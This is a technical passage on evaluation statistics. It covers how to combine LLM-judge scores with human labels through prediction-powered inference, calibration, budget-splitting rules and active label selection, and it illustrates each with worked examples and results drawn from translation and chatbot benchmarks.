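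The argument fails if the rated outputs aren't chosen at random. WMT's 2025 ratings, for example, can't correct an average over the whole test set, because the inputs whose translations differed least in chrF could not be selected. A team may give some outputs a higher chance of being rated, such as those on which the judge is unsure, as long as every output has a known, nonzero chance. It then divides each correction by that output's chance, so the correction for an output with a 50% chance counts twice.

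### The best weight

Let σₕ² and σₛ² be the variances of Δh and Δs from report to report, and ρ the correlation between them. With L rated and U unrated reports, the variance of the estimate is

σₕ²/L − 2λρσₕσₛ/L + λ²σₛ² × (1/L + 1/U)

This is a parabola in λ. Its slope is zero where λσₛ² × (1/L + 1/U) = ρσₕσₛ/L, so the best weight is

λ = ρ × (σₕ/σₛ) × U/(L + U)

and at this weight the variance is

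(σₕ²/L) × (1 − ρ² × U/(L + U))

Human ratings alone have a variance of σₕ²/L, so the judge's scores can't make the estimate worse with the best weight, but they can with the wrong one. If the human and judge differences are equally spread out and there are many unrated reports, a weight of 1 gives a larger variance than human ratings alone whenever the correlation is below 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, for example, the best weight is 0.3, and a weight of 1 makes the variance 40% larger.

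In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) estimated how the amount of hate speech differs between platforms, using human labels for 300 comments and labels from three language models for all 2,974. With a weight of 1, the error was larger than with human labels alone in five of six tests. When they fitted the correction to the human labels instead, the error was smaller than with human labels alone in all six.

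### The share of ratings saved

To reach the same variance without a judge, a team would need n rated reports, where σₕ²/n equals the variance above. Solving for L gives

L = n × (1 − ρ² × U/(L + U))

When there are many more unrated than rated reports, U/(L + U) is close to 1, and the share of ratings saved is simply ρ². For a comparison that would otherwise need 500 rated reports:

| Correlation between human and judge differences | Share saved | Rated reports still needed |
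|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 480 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 455 |
| 0.45 | 20% | 399 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 320 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 250 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 95 |

Even with a judge whose correlation is 0.6, which is respectable, the team would still have to pay for almost two thirds of the ratings. A negative correlation is just as useful as a positive one of the same size, because a scorer that reliably gives worse outputs higher scores gets a negative weight.

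Automatic scores save fewer human ratings when there are few unrated outputs. With 1,000 reports in total, a correlation of 0.6 reduces the number that need human ratings from 500 to 390. With 10,000 reports, it reduces that number to 326, close to the limit of 320.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had already made this argument for the metrics available at the time. They used control variates, a statistical technique for reducing noise in simulations. On news summaries, combining human ratings with a metric called VecSim gave a data efficiency of 1.06, which means that 100 ratings combined with the metric were as precise as 106 ratings alone. Asking the raters for edits instead of overall scores raised this to 1.15. In another comparison, replacing VecSim with ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, raised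 it from 1.03 to 1.16. Across these cases, adding the metric reduced the number of human ratings needed by about 3% to 14%.

Changing the raters' task can help because rater noise limits the correlation. The largest possible saving equals the reliability of Δh, so if half its variance is rater noise, even a perfect judge reduces the number of ratings needed by at most half.

A team can use a pilot to estimate the saving, though not very precisely. If the correlation in a pilot of 100 reports is 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.47, which corresponds to savings between 1% and 22%. How many ratings to buy with a given budget also depends on the prices of the ratings and the scores.

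### Tests on six translation data sets

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six data sets from WMT's contests of 2022 to 2024. Each has human scores for 1,098 to 1,955 inputs translated by 11 to 17 systems, along with scores from 25 to 35 automatic metrics. From each set, they repeatedly drew 20 to 200 inputs with human scores and another 800 whose human scores they hid. They then checked how close the estimates came to the full set, which they treated as the truth.

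They also calculated 95% confidence intervals from the scores of an early version of the GEMBA judge alone. These intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With PPI, the same judge's scores gave intervals that contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

A confidence interval computed from judge scores accounts only for random error. If the judge's bias is 2.5 times the standard error, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value 29% of the time. Scoring four times as many outputs halves the standard error, so the same bias becomes five standard errors and coverage falls to about 0.1%. As a benchmark grows, its published interval therefore narrows but becomes less likely to contain the score that human raters would have given.

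To compare metrics, Gao and colleagues propose the prediction-powered saving ratio: the squared correlation between human and metric differences, averaged over all pairs of systems. These are the savings in per cent:

| Data set | BLEU | chrF | COMET | Best metric | GEMBA judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 14.0 | 15.5 (MetricX) | – |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 13.5 (MetricX) | – |
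| Chinese–English, 2022 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 (COMET) | – |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 14.9 | 18.6 (COMETKiwi) | 9.0 |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 9.6 | 10.1 (COMETKiwi-XXL) | 6.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.2 | 12.4 (MetricX-24) | 6.9 |

Out of 500 rated inputs, BLEU would save between 2 and 22, the GEMBA judge between 31 and 45, and the best learned metric between 46 and 93. The effect on precision is smaller, since a saving of 12% is equivalent to an interval about 6% narrower for the same number of ratings.

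Gao and colleagues also checked the ratio, which comes from a formula, by counting how many ratings each metric saved in practice. For each pair of systems, they looked for the smallest number of rated inputs that gave an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with and without the metric. Across metrics, the total number of ratings saved correlated with the ratio at 0.86 to 0.99. Most of the savings came from pairs of systems that were hard to tell apart, because a few ratings are enough to detect a large difference even without a metric.

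A metric that ranks whole systems well doesn't necessarily save many human ratings. On the Czech–Ukrainian data, BLEU had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.892 and the GEMBA judge 0.777, yet the judge saved more ratings. PPI corrects the scorer's averages, so errors in them matter little. The scorer has to predict on which inputs one system beats the other by more than usual, which is closer to what segment-level agreement measures. This is why the lexical metrics, which ranked systems well at WMT, are of little use here.

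The judges in these data are old, and current ones probably save more human ratings. In WMT's 2026 results, Gemini 3.6 Flash had a pairwise difference correlation (PDP) of 0.736 with human ratings, which is 0.54 when squared. PDP pools all pairs of systems, so its square also reflects how well a scorer separates better systems from worse ones overall. For the best metric on each of the six data sets, the saving was between 52% and 95% of the squared PDP. If the same holds for Gemini, it would save between 28% and 51% of the ratings. That is a rough guess, since the 2026 contest also changed how people rated the translations.

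### Rating both systems on the same inputs

The formula assumes that people rate both systems' outputs for the same inputs. A team could instead have them rate A on one set of reports and B on another, but this usually wastes ratings. A difficult report tends to lower both systems' scores, and the difficulty cancels when one subtracts one score from the other. With separate inputs it doesn't cancel, and the variance of the lead rises by

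2 × covariance of the two systems' human scores / L

When Gao and colleagues used human ratings alone, rating separate inputs instead of the same ones made the variance 2.3 to 2.8 times as large in the three data sets from 2022. Rating the same inputs therefore saved about 56% to 64% of the ratings in those sets, and 14%, 15% and 36% in the other three. It adds no cost, and on all but the English–Chinese data it saved more than the best automatic metric did.

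Scoring both systems on the same inputs was also better with PPI, but the advantage was smaller. The metrics' average correlation with single human scores was between 0.27 and 0.43, depending on the data set, but only between 0.17 and 0.25 with the differences between two systems. Metrics correlate with single scores partly because some inputs are hard for every system, as in Landesberg's chatbot data, and subtracting one system's score from the other's removes this part of the correlation.

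### Small samples

In practice, the team doesn't know the best weight and has to estimate it from the rated outputs. This can bias the estimate of the lead, though the bias vanishes as the sample grows. The team can avoid the bias by estimating the weight on each half of the ratings, applying it to the other half, and averaging the two results.

A more serious problem is that the usual significance test becomes too optimistic. Gao and colleagues simulated two equally good systems with 20 rated and 800 unrated inputs. A test at the 5% level should then declare A better in 5% of the trials. The table shows how often it did, in per cent:

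| Correlation | Distribution of differences | Usual test | Usual test with the true variances | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Normal | 7.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | Many extreme values | 8.8 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | Normal | 10.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.7 | Many extreme values | 12.3 | 4.1 | 4.9 |

With human ratings alone, the usual test was never wrong more than 5.9% of the time. PPI's problem comes mainly from estimating the covariance between Δh and Δs on only 20 inputs. The formula squares this covariance, so random errors in either direction make the result too large on average. The team then overestimates how much noise the judge has removed.

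The permutation test in the last column avoids this. It subtracts the average Δs from every judge difference, then gives each input a 50% chance of having the signs of Δh and Δs reversed together. It recalculates the weight and the lead, and repeats the procedure 1,000 times. A's lead in the original data is significant if it is larger than 95% of the leads from these repetitions. The test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average, and with few ratings it detects fewer real differences than the usual test. A team with 20 or 50 rated outputs can reasonably accept these limitations in return for a false-alarm rate it can trust.

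### The limit for judges no better than the model

Low savings might seem to be a problem of weak metrics. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that there is a limit even for very accurate judges. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, it can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The theorem makes these assumptions:

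- The team wants to estimate the share of a model's outputs that are right, and both people and the judge mark each output as simply right or wrong.
- People label a random sample, and the estimate is unbiased and uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the prompts.
- The judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

Under the first two assumptions, no method has a lower variance than PPI with the best weight, so the saving can't exceed ρ². The third assumption then implies that ρ² is at most one half.

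An example helps to see why. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge's verdict is correct on 90 of the 100. The saving depends on which 10 verdicts are wrong:

| Judge | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Share of labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every wrong answer | 10 | 0 | 44% |
| Makes both kinds of error equally often | 5 | 5 | 20% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 10 | 0% |

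Even the best of these judges rejects ten right answers along with the ten wrong ones, so half the answers it rejects are right. If the model and the judge were both 99% accurate, the saving would still be at most 49.5%.

All three judges agree with people on 90% of the answers, so high agreement does not guarantee a saving. It also does not remove the need for the correction, because a judge with 90% agreement can overstate one model's accuracy by up to 10 points and understate another's by as much. Without further knowledge, the team can trust the judge's ranking of two models only if their true accuracies differ by more than 20 points.

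The best case is also unlikely, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the judge grades yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and the model is right wherever the judge is right. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge has the same wrong answer and marks it correct. The largest possible saving then falls to one ninth, or 11%. Without correction, such a judge would rank better models lower, because a model that correctly answers more of the questions the judge gets wrong matches the judge's answers less often.

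Dorner and colleagues measured what share of labels a judge model could save on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they used leading models of the time as judges and found savings above one half only when these judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbot answers, the saving came close to one half for some models but never reached it. In the earlier work with PPI that they looked at, the judge's scores rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%, which corresponds to a saving of one third.

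The theorem doesn't apply directly to the translation data, where people gave scores on a scale and the goal was to estimate the difference between two systems. The savings there were well below one half anyway.

### Stronger judges and finer scores

A judge can save more than half the human labels if it makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as that model, with ε below 1, the largest possible saving is 1 − ε/2. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes could therefore save up to 87.5% of the labels. Using a strong model to evaluate small, cheap ones may save a team a lot of money, but clearly better judges are harder to find for the newest models.

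The limit also matters less when judging is much easier than answering, for instance because the judge has a reference answer. In *CUS-QA*, Llama 3.3 70B got about 41% of the Czech text questions wrong, but as a judge with the reference it disagreed with the raters on only about 5% of its answers. The published counts give a correlation of 0.90, so the judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by 80%, although these labels were already very cheap.

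A judge that gives a probability instead of "right" or "wrong" preserves more information, which can raise the correlation. Probabilities alone don't remove the limit for PPI, however. Dorner and colleagues proved that the saving can't exceed one half if the judge's probabilities, after recalibration against human labels, match those labels no better on average than the evaluated model's accuracy. In practice, finer scores do bring a judge closer to the limit. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, using the probabilities it assigned to the answers always saved more labels than using only its preferred answer. The saving slightly exceeded one half for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate.

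Wang and Li found the same benefit in nine combinations of three text collections and three newer models. With a weight of 1, using probabilities instead of single labels reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8%. When they fitted the weight to the human labels, the reduction was only 0.6% to 4.1%, equivalent to about 1% to 8% fewer human labels, because a fitted weight already prevents much of the harm from single labels. A team that plans to use PPI should still keep the probabilities, since they usually cost little extra and decision-only judges such as JEV return them anyway.

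## Splitting the money between human labels and judge scores

A team that corrects its judge with human labels, as in prediction-powered inference, has to decide how many labels and how many judge scores to buy. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) derives a rule for this split and tests a method for combining labels and scores on chatbot answers. The expensive labels in that test came from a stronger model, GPT-5, not people.

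### Turning judge scores into predicted labels

Their method calibrates the judge, which means converting its scores to the scale of the expensive labels:

1. The cheap judge scores every output.
2. The expensive rater labels a random sample of the outputs.
3. A program uses this sample to fit a curve that predicts the label from the judge's score. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls.
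4. The program converts all the scores with this curve and averages them for each model. It then corrects the average by the mean difference between labels and converted scores in the sample.

If outputs that the judge scored 85 have an average label of 70, every 85 counts as 70. If outputs scored 90 have an average label of only 66, the curve would fall as the judge's score rises, so the program merges the two groups and gives both the average label of the merged group. A second version also uses the answer's length in the prediction, which can remove the effect of a judge's preference for long answers.

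Five models answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They were Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with another random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model with instructions to confuse and mislead users. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge. GPT-5 cost about 16 times as much per answer and used the same grading prompt. Both scored every answer, so the researchers could hide most of the GPT-5 labels and compare their estimates with the full set. These are averages over samples of 500 to 5,000 prompts and label shares of 5% to 100%:

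| Method | Pairs of models in the right order | Typical error of a model's average (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Calibrated on the score | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Calibrated on score and length | 94.4% | 0.026 |

Calibration on the score alone hardly improved the ranking, because a curve that never falls can't reverse the order of two scores. It mainly made the averages more accurate. The 95% confidence intervals from raw scores never contained the true average, while those from calibrated scores contained it about 95% of the time.

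With all the prompts and labels for 5% of the first model's answers, the method put 99% of the pairs in the right order. The paper's appendix gives 94%, the overall average, for this 5% design. About 250 labels cost $0.55 and 25,000 judge scores cost $3.50, a total 14 times lower than the $55 cost of labelling everything. For a single model, the cost would be 8.8 times lower.

The ranking test was fairly easy. Four of the ten pairs include the deliberately unhelpful model, so a method that recognised only that model and guessed the rest would get 70% right on average. GPT-4.1 nano probably predicts GPT-5's scores better than it would predict human raters' scores, since the two models come from the same company and were given the same instructions.

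Even so, their scores for single answers agreed only moderately. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed 480 labelled answers from the public part of the data and found a correlation of 0.39. The judge gave 61% of these answers exactly 0.85. Sood concludes that the judge is better at comparing answers than at measuring their quality. In comparisons on the same prompt, the judge agreed with GPT-5 in 22 of the 26 cases where it didn't call a tie. But 18 of those 26 cases involved the unhelpful model, and the judge agreed with GPT-5 in only four of the other eight.

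*CJE*, the documentation of Landesberg and Narayan's software, also describes a check against human labels. It used 29,511 records from HealthBench, where physicians had judged whether answers to health questions met set criteria. Two judge models overstated the share of criteria met by 24.5 and 13.0 percentage points. After calibration with 5% of the labels, the estimates were within about 2 points of the physicians' figure. This was a single random draw, and 5% is still almost 1,500 physician labels.

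### Where calibration failed

A curve fitted to one model's outputs can be wrong for another's. The curve from the first Llama model overstated the unhelpful model's quality by 0.31 on the scale from 0 to 1. The error didn't affect the ranking, because the unhelpful model still came last, but it would have made that model's published score far too high.

In a test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini judged programs written by several models, including itself, and the true labels came from running the code. The calibrated scores overstated GPT-4o mini's own pass rate by 6.5 percentage points.

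Calibration also failed when the labelled sample had a different mix of outcomes from the test set. In one set of comparisons, answer A was better about half the time. When the researchers calibrated on a sample in which A won 30% of the time, the estimate was 14 points too low. When A won 70% of the sample, the estimate was 14 points too high. A random sample avoids this error, but a sample of interesting or difficult cases may not.

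Landesberg and Narayan recommend auditing each model with 50 to 200 labels to check whether the labels and the converted scores have the same average. In Sood's sample, the labels had a standard deviation of 0.23 and the judge explains little of that variation, so an audit with 50 labels has a margin of error of about 0.06. Such an audit would detect a large failure, like the unhelpful model's, but could easily miss a bias of 0.03, which may be as large as the difference between two good models.

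### The square-root rule

The calibrated average has two sources of random error. With m expensive labels and n cheap scores, its variance is roughly

a/m + b/n

where a measures the error from having few labels and b the error from having judged only n outputs. Let C be the price of a label and c the price of a score. One more label lowers the variance by about a/m², so a dollar spent on labels lowers it by a/(C × m²). A dollar spent on scores lowers it by b/(c × n²). If one of these were larger, the team could reduce the error by moving money there. At the best split they are therefore equal, which gives

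m/n = √((c × a)/(C × b))

If a label costs $5, a score costs $0.01 and a equals b, the ratio of labels to scores is √0.002, or 0.0447, which is about one label for every 22 scores. Each scored output then costs $0.2336, made up of $0.01 for the score and 0.0447 × $5 for its share of the labels. A budget of $1,000 buys about 4,280 scores and 191 labels, with 96% of the money going to the labels.

The team doesn't have to hit these numbers exactly:

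| Human labels | Judge scores | Standard error compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50,000 | 36% larger |
| 150 | 25,000 | 11% larger |
| 191 | 4,280 | – |
| 195 | 2,500 | 1% larger |
| 199 | 500 | 13% larger |

The values of a and b depend on how well the judge predicts the labels. If ρ is the correlation between the calibrated scores and the labels, and σ² the variance of the labels, then a is (1 − ρ²) × σ² and b is ρ² × σ². They are equal when ρ is 0.71. For other judges, the best use of $1,000 is:

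| Correlation | Human labels | Judge scores | As precise as this many human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 197 | 1,387 | 214 |
| 0.6 | 193 | 3,245 | 293 |
| 0.71 | 191 | 4,280 | 366 |
| 0.9 | 183 | 8,453 | 882 |

A worse judge makes the result much less precise but barely changes the number of human labels to buy, because the judge's scores are cheap. At these prices, a team can spend about 95% of its budget on labels even if it doesn't know exactly how good its judge is.

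The quality of the judge affects the split much more when the prices are closer. Landesberg and Narayan estimated a/b at 0.45 for their Arena data, where a label cost 16 times as much as a score. Under the rule, the best precision then comes from labeling 17% of the answers, so their 5% was too low. With the correlation of 0.39 from Sood's sample, the share would be 59%.

The rule also assumes there are enough outputs to score. The clinical-trial team has only 1,000 reports, so for one variant it would score all 1,000 summaries for $10 and buy 198 labels. To compare two variants, people and the judge must each rate two summaries per report. Judge scores for all 1,000 reports then cost $20, and the remaining $980 covers human ratings on 98 reports. The relevant correlation is then between the human and judge score differences for each pair of summaries, which is usually lower than the correlation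 between scores for single summaries.

### Several models with one calibration

If k models share one calibration curve, the judge has to score k outputs for every prompt, but the number of labels stays the same. The ratio of labels to prompts becomes

m/n = √((k × c × a)/(C × b))

If a equals b, $1,000 buys 182 labels and 1,818 prompts for five models, or 175 labels and 1,239 prompts for ten. Calibrating each of the ten models separately would leave only about 19 labels per model.

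This saving depends on the judge making the same errors for all the models, and checking that is expensive. An audit of ten variants with 50 labels each costs $2,500 at $5 a label. *CJE* now advises labeling at least 20 randomly chosen outputs from every model, which would use up the whole $1,000. A team with that budget would do better to narrow the ten variants to two or three with the cheap judge and buy labels only for those.

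### Choosing which outputs to label

So far the labelled outputs have been a random sample. A team might get more from its labels by labelling outputs where the judge is likely to be wrong. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this without biasing the average.

Their program decides the chance π that each output gets a label. If the output does get one, the program adds the difference between the label and the judge's score, divided by π, as in prediction-powered inference with unequal chances. Let u be the expected squared error of the judge on an output. That output then contributes u/π to the variance, and its expected labelling cost is C × π. By the same argument as for the square-root rule, the best chances make u/π² equal for all outputs, so

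π = γ × √u, but at most 1

The constant γ depends on the prices and on how well the judge does overall. If u is the same for every output, the formula reduces to the fixed labelling rate of the square-root rule. If using the judge is hardly better than giving every output the average label, the formula sets the labelling rate to 100%.

For yes-or-no labels, a judge that gives a well-calibrated probability g of "yes" has an expected squared error of g × (1 − g). The square root of this is 0.5 at g = 0.5, 0.3 at g = 0.9 and 0.1 at g = 0.99. An output with g = 0.5 is therefore five times as likely to get a human label as one with g = 0.99.

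The gain over choosing outputs to label uniformly at random depends on how much the judge's reliability varies between outputs. Suppose the judge's squared error is 0.01 on half the outputs and 0.25 on the other half. With uniform random selection, the variance from labelling is proportional to the average squared error, 0.13. With the optimal selection probabilities, it is proportional to the square of the average of the errors' square roots, ((0.1 + 0.5)/2)² = 0.09, so the team needs about 31% fewer labels for the same variance. If the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.16, the reduction is only 2%.

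The experiments fit this pattern:

| Task | Expensive rater | Gain from choosing outputs instead of sampling at random |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 against Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena | Gemini 1.5 Flash, majority of ten verdicts | Small |
| The same, keeping only the quarters where the cheap rater was most and least sure | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Large |
| Answers with a supporting document | People | Small |
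| Image classification | People | About none |
| Summaries in several languages | People | Little, as the cheap rater was poor |

On the full Chatbot Arena task, active choice reached a typical error of 0.05 with about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would need. Most of this saving came from combining the two raters, since random labelling did almost as well. Active choice had a clear advantage only on data that the researchers had filtered to contain the extremes. In most of these tests, knowing the judge's errors perfectly would have brought a larger gain, so the weak point was the estimate of u.

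A bad estimate can make active choice worse than random choice. An output with a 1% chance of being labeled counts a hundred times if it is drawn, so one confident mistake by the judge can distort the average. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) reports such volatile weights in one design. In another test, on medical questions with the same answer options each time, all the active rules did significantly worse than random sampling. A team that uses active choice should therefore give every output a minimum chance of being labeled, such as half the average rate.

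### Working back from a target

A team may know how precise the result has to be before it knows its budget. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from n*, the number of human ratings that would be enough without a judge. In a two-stage design, the judge first rates all N outputs, and people then rate a random sample of n. Let R² be the squared correlation between the judge's predictions and the human ratings. The savings formula from prediction-powered inference, solved for n, then gives

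n = n* × (1 − R²)/(1 − R² × n*/N)

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.70. With 2,000 judge scores, the team needs 200 × 0.30/(1 − 0.07) = 64.5, or 65 human ratings. With 400 judge scores, it needs 93 human ratings, so 400 scores are enough if the team can afford 100 ratings. At $5 per human rating and one cent per judge score, the design with 2,000 scores costs $345 and the one with 400 costs $469, while using 200 human ratings alone would cost $1,000. Even with unlimited judge scores, the team would still need 60 human ratings.

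An R² of 0.70 corresponds to a correlation of 0.84, higher than most judges in the cases so far have reached on single outputs. If the team plans for 0.70 and the true value is 0.50, its 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge scores will be as precise as 126 human ratings instead of the planned 200.

Kim also considers dividing the outputs into groups on which the judge is more or less reliable. With two groups of 500, an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and the same target of 200, the best design needs 94 human ratings, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. By Kim's formula, simple random sampling over both groups would need about 101, so the grouping saves about 7%. The saving looks larger in Kim's own contrast for this example, which is with a poor division that needs 195. The largest saving over random sampling in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%, for an R² of 0.8 in one group and 0.1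 in the other.

### What a pilot has to measure

To use any of these formulas, a team needs the two prices and a random sample of outputs with both human ratings and judge scores. The team uses this sample to estimate the variance of the human ratings, which determines n*, and the correlation between those ratings and the judge scores. To compare two variants, people have to rate the outputs of both on the same prompts.

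A correlation of 0.6 between judge scores and human ratings on 100 pilot outputs is compatible with true values from 0.46 to 0.71. Over that range, matching the precision of 200 human ratings alone could require from 105 to 162 human ratings when combined with 2,000 judge scores. Kim suggests planning with a cautiously low R² (the squared correlation).

Active choice also needs an estimate of the judge's error on each output. A team should first check on labelled outputs that the judge is wrong more often when it reports low confidence. In Li and colleagues' tests of JEV, confidence was no better than chance at predicting errors on some tasks. If several judges are available, *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for choosing which to use and how often. It relies mainly on the cheaper judges when the budget is small and adds the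 expensive ones as the budget grows. The method needs pilot data on how each judge's scores vary with the human ratings and with the other judges' scores.

Angelopoulos and colleagues labelled the first 200 outputs in some of their experiments to estimate these quantities. At $5 a label, that would cost $1,000, so a team with a budget of that size can't afford a separate pilot. It can count the pilot labels towards the final result, as Angelopoulos and colleagues did. It can also plan with labels from earlier rounds, as they did when they set the labelling rates from comparisons between other models. Rates based on outdated labels make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, provided the team samples new outputs at random with known probabilities and uses the labels for those outputs to correct the judge's scores.
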